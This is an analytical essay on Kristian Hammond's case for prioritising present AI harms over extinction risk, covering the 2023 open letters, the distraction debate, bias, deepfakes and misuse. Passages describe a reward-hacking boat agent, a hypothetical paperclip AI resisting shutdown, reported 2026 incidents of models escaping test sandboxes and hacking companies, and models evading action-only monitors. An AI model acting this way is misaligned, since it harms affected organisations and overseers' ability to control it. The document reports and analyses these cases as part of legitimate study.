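# Kristian Hammond's case for putting present AI harms before fears of extinction

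## Who Kristian Hammond is and what the 2023 dispute over AI extinction was about

Kristian (Kris) Hammond is a professor of computer science at Northwestern University. He was building software that writes English prose more than a decade before ChatGPT, and he now runs a research center on AI safety. Since 2023 he has argued that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts from the harms that AI already does. He was responding to several of the best-known people in the field, who warned within about ten weeks in the spring of 2023 that AI could slip out of human control or even end human life. Others in the field replied that these people were worrying about the wrong problem.

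### From philosophy to language software

Hammond studied philosophy at Yale because he wanted to understand intelligence and thought, and he planned to go to law school afterwards, according to *Riding the AI Wave*, a profile by Morris (2025) for Northwestern's alumni magazine. Then Chris Riesbeck, a fellow member of a local science-fiction club, suggested that he try working as a programmer, and after nine months of it he chose computing over law. He earned a doctorate in computer science at Yale in 1986, founded an AI laboratory at the University of Chicago and moved to Northwestern in 1998.

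Hammond made his name with Narrative Science, a company that grew out of a student project he supervised there. Levin's *Sportswriting Is Monkey Business* describes the project's program, StatsMonkey, which graduate students John Templon and Nick Allen wrote. The program used a game's box score and play-by-play record to work out which plays and players had mattered, chose a story line to fit and produced a recap under the byline "The Machine." In 2010 Hammond, his Northwestern colleague Larry Birnbaum and Stuart Frankel, a former advertising-technology executive, started Narrative Science to turn the idea into a business.

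Its main product was Quill, whose design is relevant to what Hammond later said about chatbots. A user entered the statistics of a Little League game, for example, in a mobile app. Quill analyzed the numbers for patterns, selected the ones worth reporting (a rout makes a different story from a close game) and put them into sentences. For this it relied on an ontology, a formal description of the things in a domain and how they relate (in baseball, pitchers, hitters, balls, strikes and runs), and on a stock of different ways to express each relation. Hammond called this an "old-school AI" strategy, according to *Algorithmic Authors*, a 2015 Communications of the ACM article on the young industry. One recap from that April reported that the winning pitcher had allowed two runs over two and a third innings, struck out four and walked two. By then large companies were using Quill to write management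 reports from their internal data.

Such software could still get things wrong. James Kotecki of Automated Insights, a competitor, warned that changing a single word could create a factual error. But Quill started with facts and put them into words. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, instead continues a text with whatever words are likely to come next, given the text it has learned from. Hammond told Morris that chatbots look for "the most likely answer" rather than the right one, which is why an early chatbot might have given George Clooney's age as 36, his age when he was most famous. Once a week Hammond asks ChatGPT for a biography of his father, an archaeologist who excavated for decades in the Middle East. It sometimes describes his father as a sort of Indiana Jones and sometimes as a tech entrepreneur.

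The business software company Salesforce bought Narrative Science in 2021, but Hammond's laboratory has kept working on the same problem. In *SATYRN*, Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues (2024), with Hammond as last author, tried to get a language model's fluency while still drawing the facts from a database. Their system runs ordinary analyses on structured data, converts the results into written facts, and then gives those facts to a language model to write up. The idea looks like Quill's, with a language model doing the final step. Over 86% of the claims in the system's reports were accurate, against 57% for GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of OpenAI's model that could run its own analyses. The advantage held even when a small model did the writing. GPT-4 Code Interpreter is old by now, so we can't infer much about current chatbots from the gap, but the work shows that Hammond's group thinks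 the remedy lies in the design of the whole system around the model.

Six years before the 2023 dispute, Hammond had already opposed a well-publicized call to halt a line of AI work. In August 2017, Elon Musk and other technologists asked the UN to ban "killer robots." Hammond, who once sat on a policy committee run by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, came out against the ban. "Prohibition leads to secrecy," he said in Northwestern University's *An All-Out Ban on 'Killer Robots' Could Have Unintended Consequences* (2017). He argued that AI research needed transparency above all, and that people needed to understand intelligent machines before deploying them. He did not argue then that the alarm was a distraction.

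Today he directs Northwestern's master's program in artificial intelligence and the university's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI). UL Research Institutes, a safety-science organization, sponsors CASMI, which connects researchers from different disciplines who work out how to evaluate, design and build AI that is safe, equitable and beneficial.

### Existential risk, superintelligence and present harm

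In this debate, existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People define it differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026, notes that some who estimate the chance of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Two people who both say "10%" may therefore disagree a good deal about how likely each of these outcomes is.

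Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a computer system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes this definition and sets out the usual argument for how superintelligence could lead to catastrophe. Once AI systems are about as capable as people, developers could use them to improve AI, and each improved system would be better at making the next. But nobody has a reliable way to give a machine exactly the goal its developers intend. This is the alignment problem, and it already occurs in small systems. In one experiment, developers trained a program to collect points in a boat-racing game, assuming this would teach it to win. It learned to go round in circles collecting points without finishing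 the race.

The mistake is funny in a game, but it would be catastrophic in Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, where a superintelligent system has the goal of making paper clips. The system takes resources away from everything else and resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't make paper clips when it is off. A badly chosen goal and enough ability are sufficient for this, even if the system doesn't hate people. People could also cause a catastrophe without a rogue machine, by using very capable AI to make weapons.

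Present harm is damage that AI systems already do to people, such as biased decisions or false medical records. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an early 2024 opinion piece in Scientific American, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily M. Bender list harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers.

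Present AI harms and existential risk can overlap. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, argued in 2022 that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. If she is right, AI could make an existential catastrophe more likely without being superintelligent, or even as intelligent as a person.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, developers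 and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce.

The letter asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization," and people remember it as a warning about runaway machines. The same paragraph also asked about propaganda and lost jobs. The letter called for watermarks for synthetic media, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and new regulators, among other measures. More than 1,800 people, including Musk, had signed it by the end of March, and the total eventually passed 31,000.

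Geoffrey Hinton did not sign. His research on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, had earned him a share of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and the nickname "godfather of AI." He thought a pause was unrealistic because if Americans stopped, "people in China wouldn't" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*). On May 1, however, Hinton, then 75, announced that he had left Google so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company.

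Hinton had changed his mind about the timing. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in another interview, which Fortune (2023) quoted. In the near term, he feared fake images and text good enough that people could no longer tell what was true, and machines taking over people's jobs. Two days after the news broke, he told a conference that AI was a fairly imminent "existential threat," MIT Sloan reported.

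On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the shortest and most famous of the warnings, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* explained that it was short because experts found it hard to voice their most severe worries, and a brief text would let them see how many others shared them. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems, but nobody from Meta's leadership. Hinton signed this one. It did not call for anyone to stop anything, which probably made it easier for him and the executives to sign.

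### The two camps and their reasons

Hinton and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, were among those who wanted existential risk taken seriously at once. AI capabilities had arrived decades sooner than Hinton had expected, and he thought scientists should not scale the systems up further until they understood whether they could control them. Hendrycks told Reuters that it made sense to consider events that look unlikely but would be devastating. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he pointed out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place." His argument requires only that the chance of catastrophe is not negligible and that safeguards take a long time to build.

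The pause letter's critics included Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who were unhappy that it cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots." They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

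Part of their objection was about responsibility. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that harms from AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems." They therefore wanted regulators to demand transparency and accountability and to stop exploitative labor practices. Blaming AI itself can draw attention away from the companies that sell it.

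The dispute was also about what the technology is. Hanna and Bender wrote that language models do not understand their output and cannot reason, so the idea of all-powerful machines going rogue was a fantasy. Their claim about reasoning has become less plausible as the models have improved, but the harms they listed do not depend on it. For example, a false face-recognition match can send an innocent person to jail.

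The objection closest to Hammond's is the distraction claim, that attention to existential risk reduces attention to, or action on, present harms. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Bove found two versions of the claim circulating that May. Some experts thought it counterproductive to discuss future dangers while misinformation and bias were already doing damage. Others accused chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman of raising the subject to distract from the faults of their products.

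The accusation about motive fits Hinton poorly, since he gave up a job at Google to speak, and it hardly fits the many academics who signed the extinction statement any better. The claim about effects could be true even if every signatory was sincere. Evidence about news coverage, budgets and laws could support or undermine it.

The people accused of causing the distraction did not accept that anyone had to choose between present and future risks. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters that short-term and long-term risks both deserved to be taken seriously, and Hendrycks listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate problems. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February and belonged to neither camp, held a similar view. VentureBeat reported that she endorsed a working group's view that present-day harms and uncertain future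 hazards both "warrant urgent attention." The disagreement was therefore narrower than the tone of the exchanges suggested. It was about which problems should come first when time and money are short, and whether work on one takes anything from the other.

The dispute resumed in the fall of 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives," and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10% (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues for a much higher chance, about 50%, but gives no deadline. That November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a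 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Marcus (2026) still makes the distraction claim in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complaining that a constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse while AI is already causing harm. But the sides have changed since 2023. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for NPR, describes a range of competing factions, and Franzen worries most about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, a fear that belongs to neither of the 2023 camps.

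## The argument for acting on present harms first

Hammond made his case in four broadcast interviews between May and October 2023. He said that extinction was not a worry for today, that the idea was overdramatic, and that talk of it was a distraction. He tended to treat these claims as one, but each needs its own evidence because some could be true and others false.

### The interviews of 2023

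On May 22, 2023, three weeks after Hinton left Google, Hammond appeared on *Chicago Tonight*, a local public television program. The host asked whether viewers should share Hinton's larger fears, and Hammond said no, "not today" (WTTW, *Debate Continues Over Danger, Usefulness of AI*, 2023). He compared Hinton to someone whose very drunk friend says he is driving home. Instead of taking the friend's keys, this person explains alcoholism and the long-term effects of drinking on the body.

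Hammond listed problems that he thought people should deal with at once, including AI systems that are biased, are somewhat addictive or cause depression in girls and young women. He said Hinton had spent his life in the field and knew all this, and Hammond was puzzled that Hinton had picked that moment to talk about the long term. According to WTTW News' *Tech Leaders, Policy Makers Weigh Both Risks and Potential*, Hammond complained that nobody was dealing with "a whole bunch of harms we could actually address immediately."

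The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement eight days later. Hammond replied to it on the radio program Steve Cochran on The Big 89. He must have done so within two days, since CASMI lists the interview under May. CASMI headlined the interview "Focus Needs to Be On Current AI Risks, Not Existential Threat." The program's note, *Center for A.I. Safety says artificial intelligence poses 'risk of extinction'*, adds that he would also discuss the benefits AI could bring under "reasonable regulation."

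Hammond made this argument most fully in June, when he spoke to Scripps News. He called the idea that AI could wipe out humanity "shockingly overly dramatic" and a "distraction," according to the article that 10News carried. He worried more about "us getting stuck in the world of Skynet," the murderous computer system in the Terminator films, than about anyone building it. People were thinking about the long term, he said, and "we're actually not taking action on the short." He wanted rules on biased, addictive and depressing systems "today." He also complained that technology executives asked for regulation but declined to do what it should require of them.

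In October CBS News ran an interview under the headline "Most AI-domination scenarios 'quite stupid,' distract from real issues: AI safety expert." The expert is Hammond, according to CASMI's list, so "quite stupid" is very probably his phrase. But "most" is the headline writer's word, and we can't tell from two quoted words which scenarios he meant or what he thought was wrong with them.

Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might still think that talking about it takes time away from dealing with wrongful arrests. Another might find the idea of extinction absurd but think that talking about it is harmless.

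### Improbability and machine reasoning

In the WTTW and Scripps interviews, Hammond gave no probability of extinction and no step-by-step argument that it was low. His account of the technology comes closest to such an argument. He told WTTW that language models do one thing unbelievably well, which is to guess the next word. In the fall of 2025 he told Morris more bluntly, "They aren't reasoning. They just hold words together." He was explaining why chatbots have trouble with recent events, so treating the remark as a reason to dismiss extinction is an inference. It is a natural one, because a machine that only strings words together doesn't seem likely to take over the world. The profile also mentions the public's fixation on "sentient machines turning rogue," but that is Morris's sentence, and Hammond may or may not agree with it.

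His 2024 commentaries are more open to the possibility of machine reasoning. In July he wrote "Vision or Mirage?", published by CASMI, in response to OpenAI's five-step plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as people do. In August he wrote *OpenAI's Strawberry*, about a reasoning model that OpenAI was then developing. He used the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking (Type 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (Type 2), and said that language models worked much like Type 1.

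One of his examples was the question "Who was president when George Clooney was born?" To answer it, you first have to find the year, 1961, and then the president, Kennedy. The first ChatGPT guessed poorly because little text connects Clooney's biography to presidents. OpenAI then trained later models on examples that broke such questions into steps. Hammond was interested in the thinking of OpenAI's staff, who had noticed the failure, worked out a remedy and collected the right data. He wanted machines to do that for themselves. When models "begin to teach themselves how to think," he wrote, "we'll truly be entering the realm of AGI." So in 2024 he thought machines lacked deliberate reasoning but might acquire it.

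The claim that "they aren't reasoning" no longer describes the best systems well. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's AI, Claude, had found the proof, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Claude may still produce its text a word at a time, but Lean rejects any proof with a false step, so whatever happens inside Claude does the same job as a mathematician's reasoning.

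A defender of Hammond could reply that Alpöge guided the approach and that a proof checker is meant to catch mistakes, so the credit belongs to a larger system. That is fair, and it fits how Hammond's own laboratory surrounds a language model with more reliable parts. But it adds little to the case against fears of extinction, since the people who fear AI also have models with tools in mind.

Their argument also doesn't need a machine that thinks the way people do. Hinton explained why in a PBS NewsHour interview by Bennett and Cuevas on May 5, 2023, *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*. Someone who wants to get to the airport sets subgoals, such as finding a taxi. A machine that can set its own subgoals will quite quickly infer that more control makes almost any goal easier to reach, so it may try to get more. Hinton deliberately left sentience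 out of the argument. The machine has to plan well, whether or not we call the planning "reasoning."

The proof therefore removes one reason for thinking that AI could never be dangerous in this way. But it isn't evidence that a machine would seek power, and an AI that is brilliant at mathematics can still be easy to switch off.

It is hard to tell whether Hammond has changed his mind. In September 2026, ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* reported that computer scientists at Northwestern and the University of Chicago considered fears of an imminent threat to humanity largely exaggerated. FOX 32 Chicago's undated clip *AI safety fears grow as experts warn technology could spiral* also includes comments from "a Northwestern University AI expert". Neither station's summary names the Northwestern experts, so crediting Hammond with either view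 would be a guess.

### The drunk friend and the cost of waiting

The story of the drunk friend is Hammond's best argument, and it works even if extinction is not improbable. Alcoholism is a real disease and it kills people. If the comparison is apt, the long-term danger from AI is real too, and Hinton's mistake is only about what to do tonight. The argument needs four premises:

- The friend is about to do something dangerous.
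- Somebody at the bar can prevent it by taking the keys.
- Explaining alcoholism gets in the way of taking the keys.
- The explanation will do just as much good tomorrow.

AI was certainly doing damage in 2023, so the argument's first premise holds. It is less clear that anyone was in a position to stop the damage. Taking a drunk's car keys is quick, but a rule against addictive software requires a definition of "addictive" and a regulator to enforce it. Hammond told Scripps that people understood these harms really well and that "no one's moving," so he probably thought the obstacle was a lack of will. The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms needs its own evidence.

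"Not today" depends on the last premise, that the long-term problem can wait. Alcoholism usually develops over years and leaves time for treatment, but superintelligence might not leave time for a response. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that if superintelligence does threaten human existence, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

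Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency can do one job this year and another next year. Rules on present harms would prevent 1,000 deaths in each year they are in force. Work on controlling advanced AI would cut the chance of losing all eight billion people by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives on average. The control work saves more lives, but which job should come first depends on how much is lost by delaying each one. Delaying the rules by a year means 1,000 more deaths. If the control work will be just as useful next year, delaying it loses nothing, and the agency should start with the rules, as Hammond wants. If there is a 25% chance that next year will be too late, delaying the control work loses 2,000 lives on average, so it should come first. At a one in eight chance, the two orders are equally good.

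The probability of extinction also matters. If the control work cut the risk by only one in ten million, it would save 800 lives on average, and the rules would come first even if next year were certain to be too late for the control work. Brookings grants that AI could pose extreme risks but would address present harms first because researchers have limited resources. Limited resources force a choice, but they favor present harms only if delaying the control work would make little difference or the risk is very small.

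*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a Nature editorial against AI "doomsday" talk, takes its title from the opposing view that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. This view is weakened by the fact that nobody can measure such probabilities, and it is reasonable to distrust calculations based on unmeasured one-in-a-million chances.

Waiting looks riskier now than it did in May 2023, when ChatGPT was less than six months old. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). After the two-week pause in training, the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) remained on hold. In early August Meta disclosed that a model it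 was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organization's system because a testing company had misconfigured its setup. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company wrote that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

None of this is anywhere near extinction, and Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, offers a less alarming explanation. He argues that OpenAI took ordinary AI agents, which millions of software developers use every day with few problems, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released them into "poorly fenced digital wilds." He blames reckless people obsessed with superintelligence. Hammond, who blames companies for much of what AI does, might well agree. But whoever was at fault, the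 models acted outside their developers' control, and a hacked company is a present harm. Anyone who wants to deal with present harms first therefore has to work on containing models as well as on bias and addiction.

People may also be losing the means to check on these systems. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report that drew on 25 expert interviews. It covered how people audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents, and what could weaken that oversight. By December the institute had evidence that oversight was getting harder, which it published in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Frontier models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only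 their actions. If oversight gets worse each year, delaying work on control makes that work less valuable, though nobody knows by how much. Hammond could fairly say that "not today" was an answer about 2023.

Experts don't divide neatly into those worried about present harms and those worried about future ones. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose which three of 24 kinds of risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Hammond often warns about overreliance, which means accepting a system's output without the checking it needs. The category that covered overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth when specialists rated severity.

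### The distraction claim

Hammond complained to Scripps that nobody was acting. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by AI researchers, makes a broader claim, warning that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and other researchers from more pressing risks. Of these groups, the public is the easiest to test for this distraction.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those in the New York Times. Participants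 then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines frightened people a little, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the rise in the third was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. If fear of a catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms, their concern about those harms should have fallen.

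One result does fit Hammond's argument. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after the correction. But the drop did not recur in the third study, which was larger, with 4,800 participants. People in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

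These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a limited amount of worry. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes told the University of Zurich only that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. Hammond's claim, however, was about action. A survey participant can rate every risk highly, but a legislative committee has a limited number of days for hearings. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

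Swoboda and colleagues examined several ways that talk of existential risk might distract from present harms, and found little evidence for any of them. Whether legislators were distracted has to be judged by what they did. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also questioned the suspicion that talk of doom attracts investment, thinking it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had brought in the money and that fears of extinction followed.

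Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but anyone can check the laws. They show that politicians could attend to existential risk and still act on present harms. Politicians might still have done more about those harms if they had ignored existential risk, and California's legislature did spend time on the bill that Newsom vetoed. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some tradeoffs. For example, someone worried about bias might pay to clean up training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

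Hammond said that people already understood the present harms of AI really well, which makes it hard to blame talk of extinction for much of the failure to act on them. Biased and addictive systems were in use long before the spring of 2023, and legislators mostly left them alone in years when few legislators heard anything about extinction. Such talk can't have started the neglect, though it may have prolonged it.

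Hinton had also raised present harms. On PBS, 17 days before Hammond's interview, he named fake news, polarization, job losses, bias and discrimination before he turned to machines taking control. When Bennett asked whether such fears distracted from present harms, Hinton replied, "I don't want to distract from those," and said that people should work on them too. He had focused on machines taking control because many people were already talking about the other risks, and because he thought that rival countries could cooperate against a threat to all of them.

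A sounder complaint about extinction talk may be that it doesn't move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced lasting public mobilization, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. They work for organizations with an interest in campaigning, so they care about what works. If they are right, even someone whose greatest fear is extinction has a practical reason to talk about present harms.

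Congress is probably the best place to look now for evidence that speculative fears distract from present harms. By August 2026, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. But they were responding to break-ins that had already happened, so the bill is a poor example of such distraction. To show that it distracted anyone, a critic would have to find a measure on bias or addictive design that stalled because lawmakers were busy with the bill.

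## The harms Hammond names and how their order changed

Hammond does not seem to have published a ranked list of AI's harms, so any order has to be reconstructed from dated interviews and commentaries. In 2023 he talked mostly about biased, addictive and depressing systems. In 2024 his commentaries on harm turned largely to misinformation, deepfakes and unreliable output. By the fall of 2025 he was most alarmed that people might lose the ability to reason.

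### From biased systems to lost reasoning

In the June 2023 interview that 10News reported, Hammond listed the harms twice in different orders, so the order is weak evidence of how he ranked them. The first time he began with bias, followed by addiction and depression. The second time he began with depression and addiction, added systems that "convince us to do things we don't want to do," and put bias last. He was already worried about unreliable output in January, when he said ChatGPT's essays "always sound good" but often contain things that aren't true, according to WTTW News' *ChatGPT* (2023).

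Between April and December 2024, Hammond wrote more than fifty short commentaries, which CASMI lists as "Notes on the News." None has bias, addiction or depression in its title, but several concern political deepfakes, propaganda or hallucinations (false statements that language models make up). Because he was reacting to the news in an election year, the change of subject may reflect the headlines as much as his priorities.

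The evidence for 2025 is better because Hammond made the comparison himself. "Many people think bias is the most important problem in AI," he told Morris, but he said it was impossible to build a system without bias. He thought it was most important to understand how people would use a system in the real world. His example was a system so good at answering questions that its users lose the skill of answering them.

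### Addictive design and depression

Hammond's early warnings about addiction and depression were probably about social media, where a ranking system learns what keeps each person looking and shows more of it. Some of the best evidence comes from *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022), which compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job.

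However, Facebook then had very little of the machine-learned ranking it uses now. The researchers favored the explanation that students compared themselves unfavorably with one another. Social media can evidently depress people without much AI, so it is hard to tell how much AI adds to the harm.

### Bias

A system that learns from biased records can repeat the bias. Morris cites police departments that use AI to turn body-camera audio into incident reports. If the AI learned from past reports that linked certain groups with crime, its drafts may do the same. The example is in Morris's words, though Hammond had written a commentary on AI in policing in September 2024.

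Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, explains that a language model converts the audio into a narrative with a few blanks, which the officer fills in before editing and submitting the text. This is often the only official account of what happened, and it can affect whether a judge keeps someone in jail before trial and what plea bargain a prosecutor offers. A loaded word in the draft could therefore influence both the official account and these decisions.

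Outsiders can't tell how biased the drafts are. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) argues that without published test results, neither defense attorneys nor the police can judge the tools. In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, became the first in the country to announce that they would refuse AI-drafted police reports. But prosecutors can only refuse these reports if they can identify them. According to an opinion article in Policing Insight, some police chiefs didn't know which of their reports AI had drafted, because officers pasted the text into reports that they presented as their own.

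The closest good test covers language models in general. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed models something a defendant had said, in either African American English or standard American English, and asked for a verdict. The models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. These models are now old, and none was writing a police report. But body cameras record people's dialects, and a model that judges speakers by dialect could easily describe them differently in its reports.

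Hammond is right that no system is free of bias, but it doesn't follow that bias matters less than he used to think. No car is perfectly safe either, but some are much safer than others. His point about use is stronger, since slanted wording that does little damage in a private diary could help convict someone if it appears in a police report.

### Misinformation

After OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in February 2024, Hammond told CNN that the "clarity of truth we thought we had" with photographs and video was gone. Labeling fake videos may not restore it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime. Many viewers still relied on it to judge the person's guilt, even after a warning that this particular video was fake.

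In Northwestern Engineering's *Creating Future Truth*, an interview that appears to date from 2025, Hammond is less worried about fake content in journalism than about the systems that choose what people read. These systems recommend news that resembles what a reader and similar readers chose before. Hammond said this produces "news-filter bubbles and eventually weaponization of information." As opposing views disappear from the feed, the people who hold them come to seem fringe and radical.

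Experiments support only part of this. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users for three months during the 2020 election. The users' political attitudes did not measurably change. If bubbles work as Hammond describes, the cut should have made users somewhat less hostile to the other side, unless three months was too short to undo the effects of years of reading.

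How hostile a post is may matter more than which side it comes from. During the 2024 campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party up or down. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, they report that people's feelings about the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The shift is small, but the experiment was short, and ranking systems run continuously for millions of people. Hammond therefore has good reason to worry about recommendation systems, though perhaps not mainly because of bubbles.

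### Misuse in schools and in war

Hammond's *Pornographic Deepfakes in Schools*, from April 2024, discussed a New Jersey school where students had used AI to make nude images of their classmates. The school tried to protect the girls but did not think to call the police. Hammond compared this to a school that reacts to a stabbing by suspending the attacker for two days and telling everyone else to leave their knives at home. He pointed out that sexual images of children were already illegal, whatever software had made them.

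In a national survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 40% of students knew of a deepfake of any kind that depicted someone connected with their school in the 2023–24 school year (Education Week, 2024). The center's report, *In Deep Trouble*, put the share who knew of a sexual one at 15%. Deepfakes were still a growing problem for schools in January 2026, according to an AP report (Hollingsworth, 2026).

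Hammond wanted authorities to act against the spread of fake nude images and leave the technology alone, because photo manipulation is everywhere and very useful. This argument works well for photo editors and phone cameras, but less well for sites that only produce fake nudes, which a government could ban without restricting those other tools. Hammond himself said there were "literally 10,000 sites" where people could make such images.

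Hammond's other example that month, in *Use of AI in War*, came from reports about two Israeli military systems. Lavender suggests people to target, and Gospel suggests buildings. A human officially makes each decision, but Hammond thought that in practice the human was "little more than rubber stamping" the suggestions, because the whole purpose of the systems was to find targets faster.

According to Sylvia (2025), the Israeli military says the systems only help analysts manage intelligence, but media reports describe a cursory human check of under a minute. Sylvia finds the military's account hard to reconcile with the number of targets it struck early in the war. Hammond's complaint would apply even to a system that was usually right, because if the person checking has no time to disagree, the machine has in effect made the decision.

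### Overreliance

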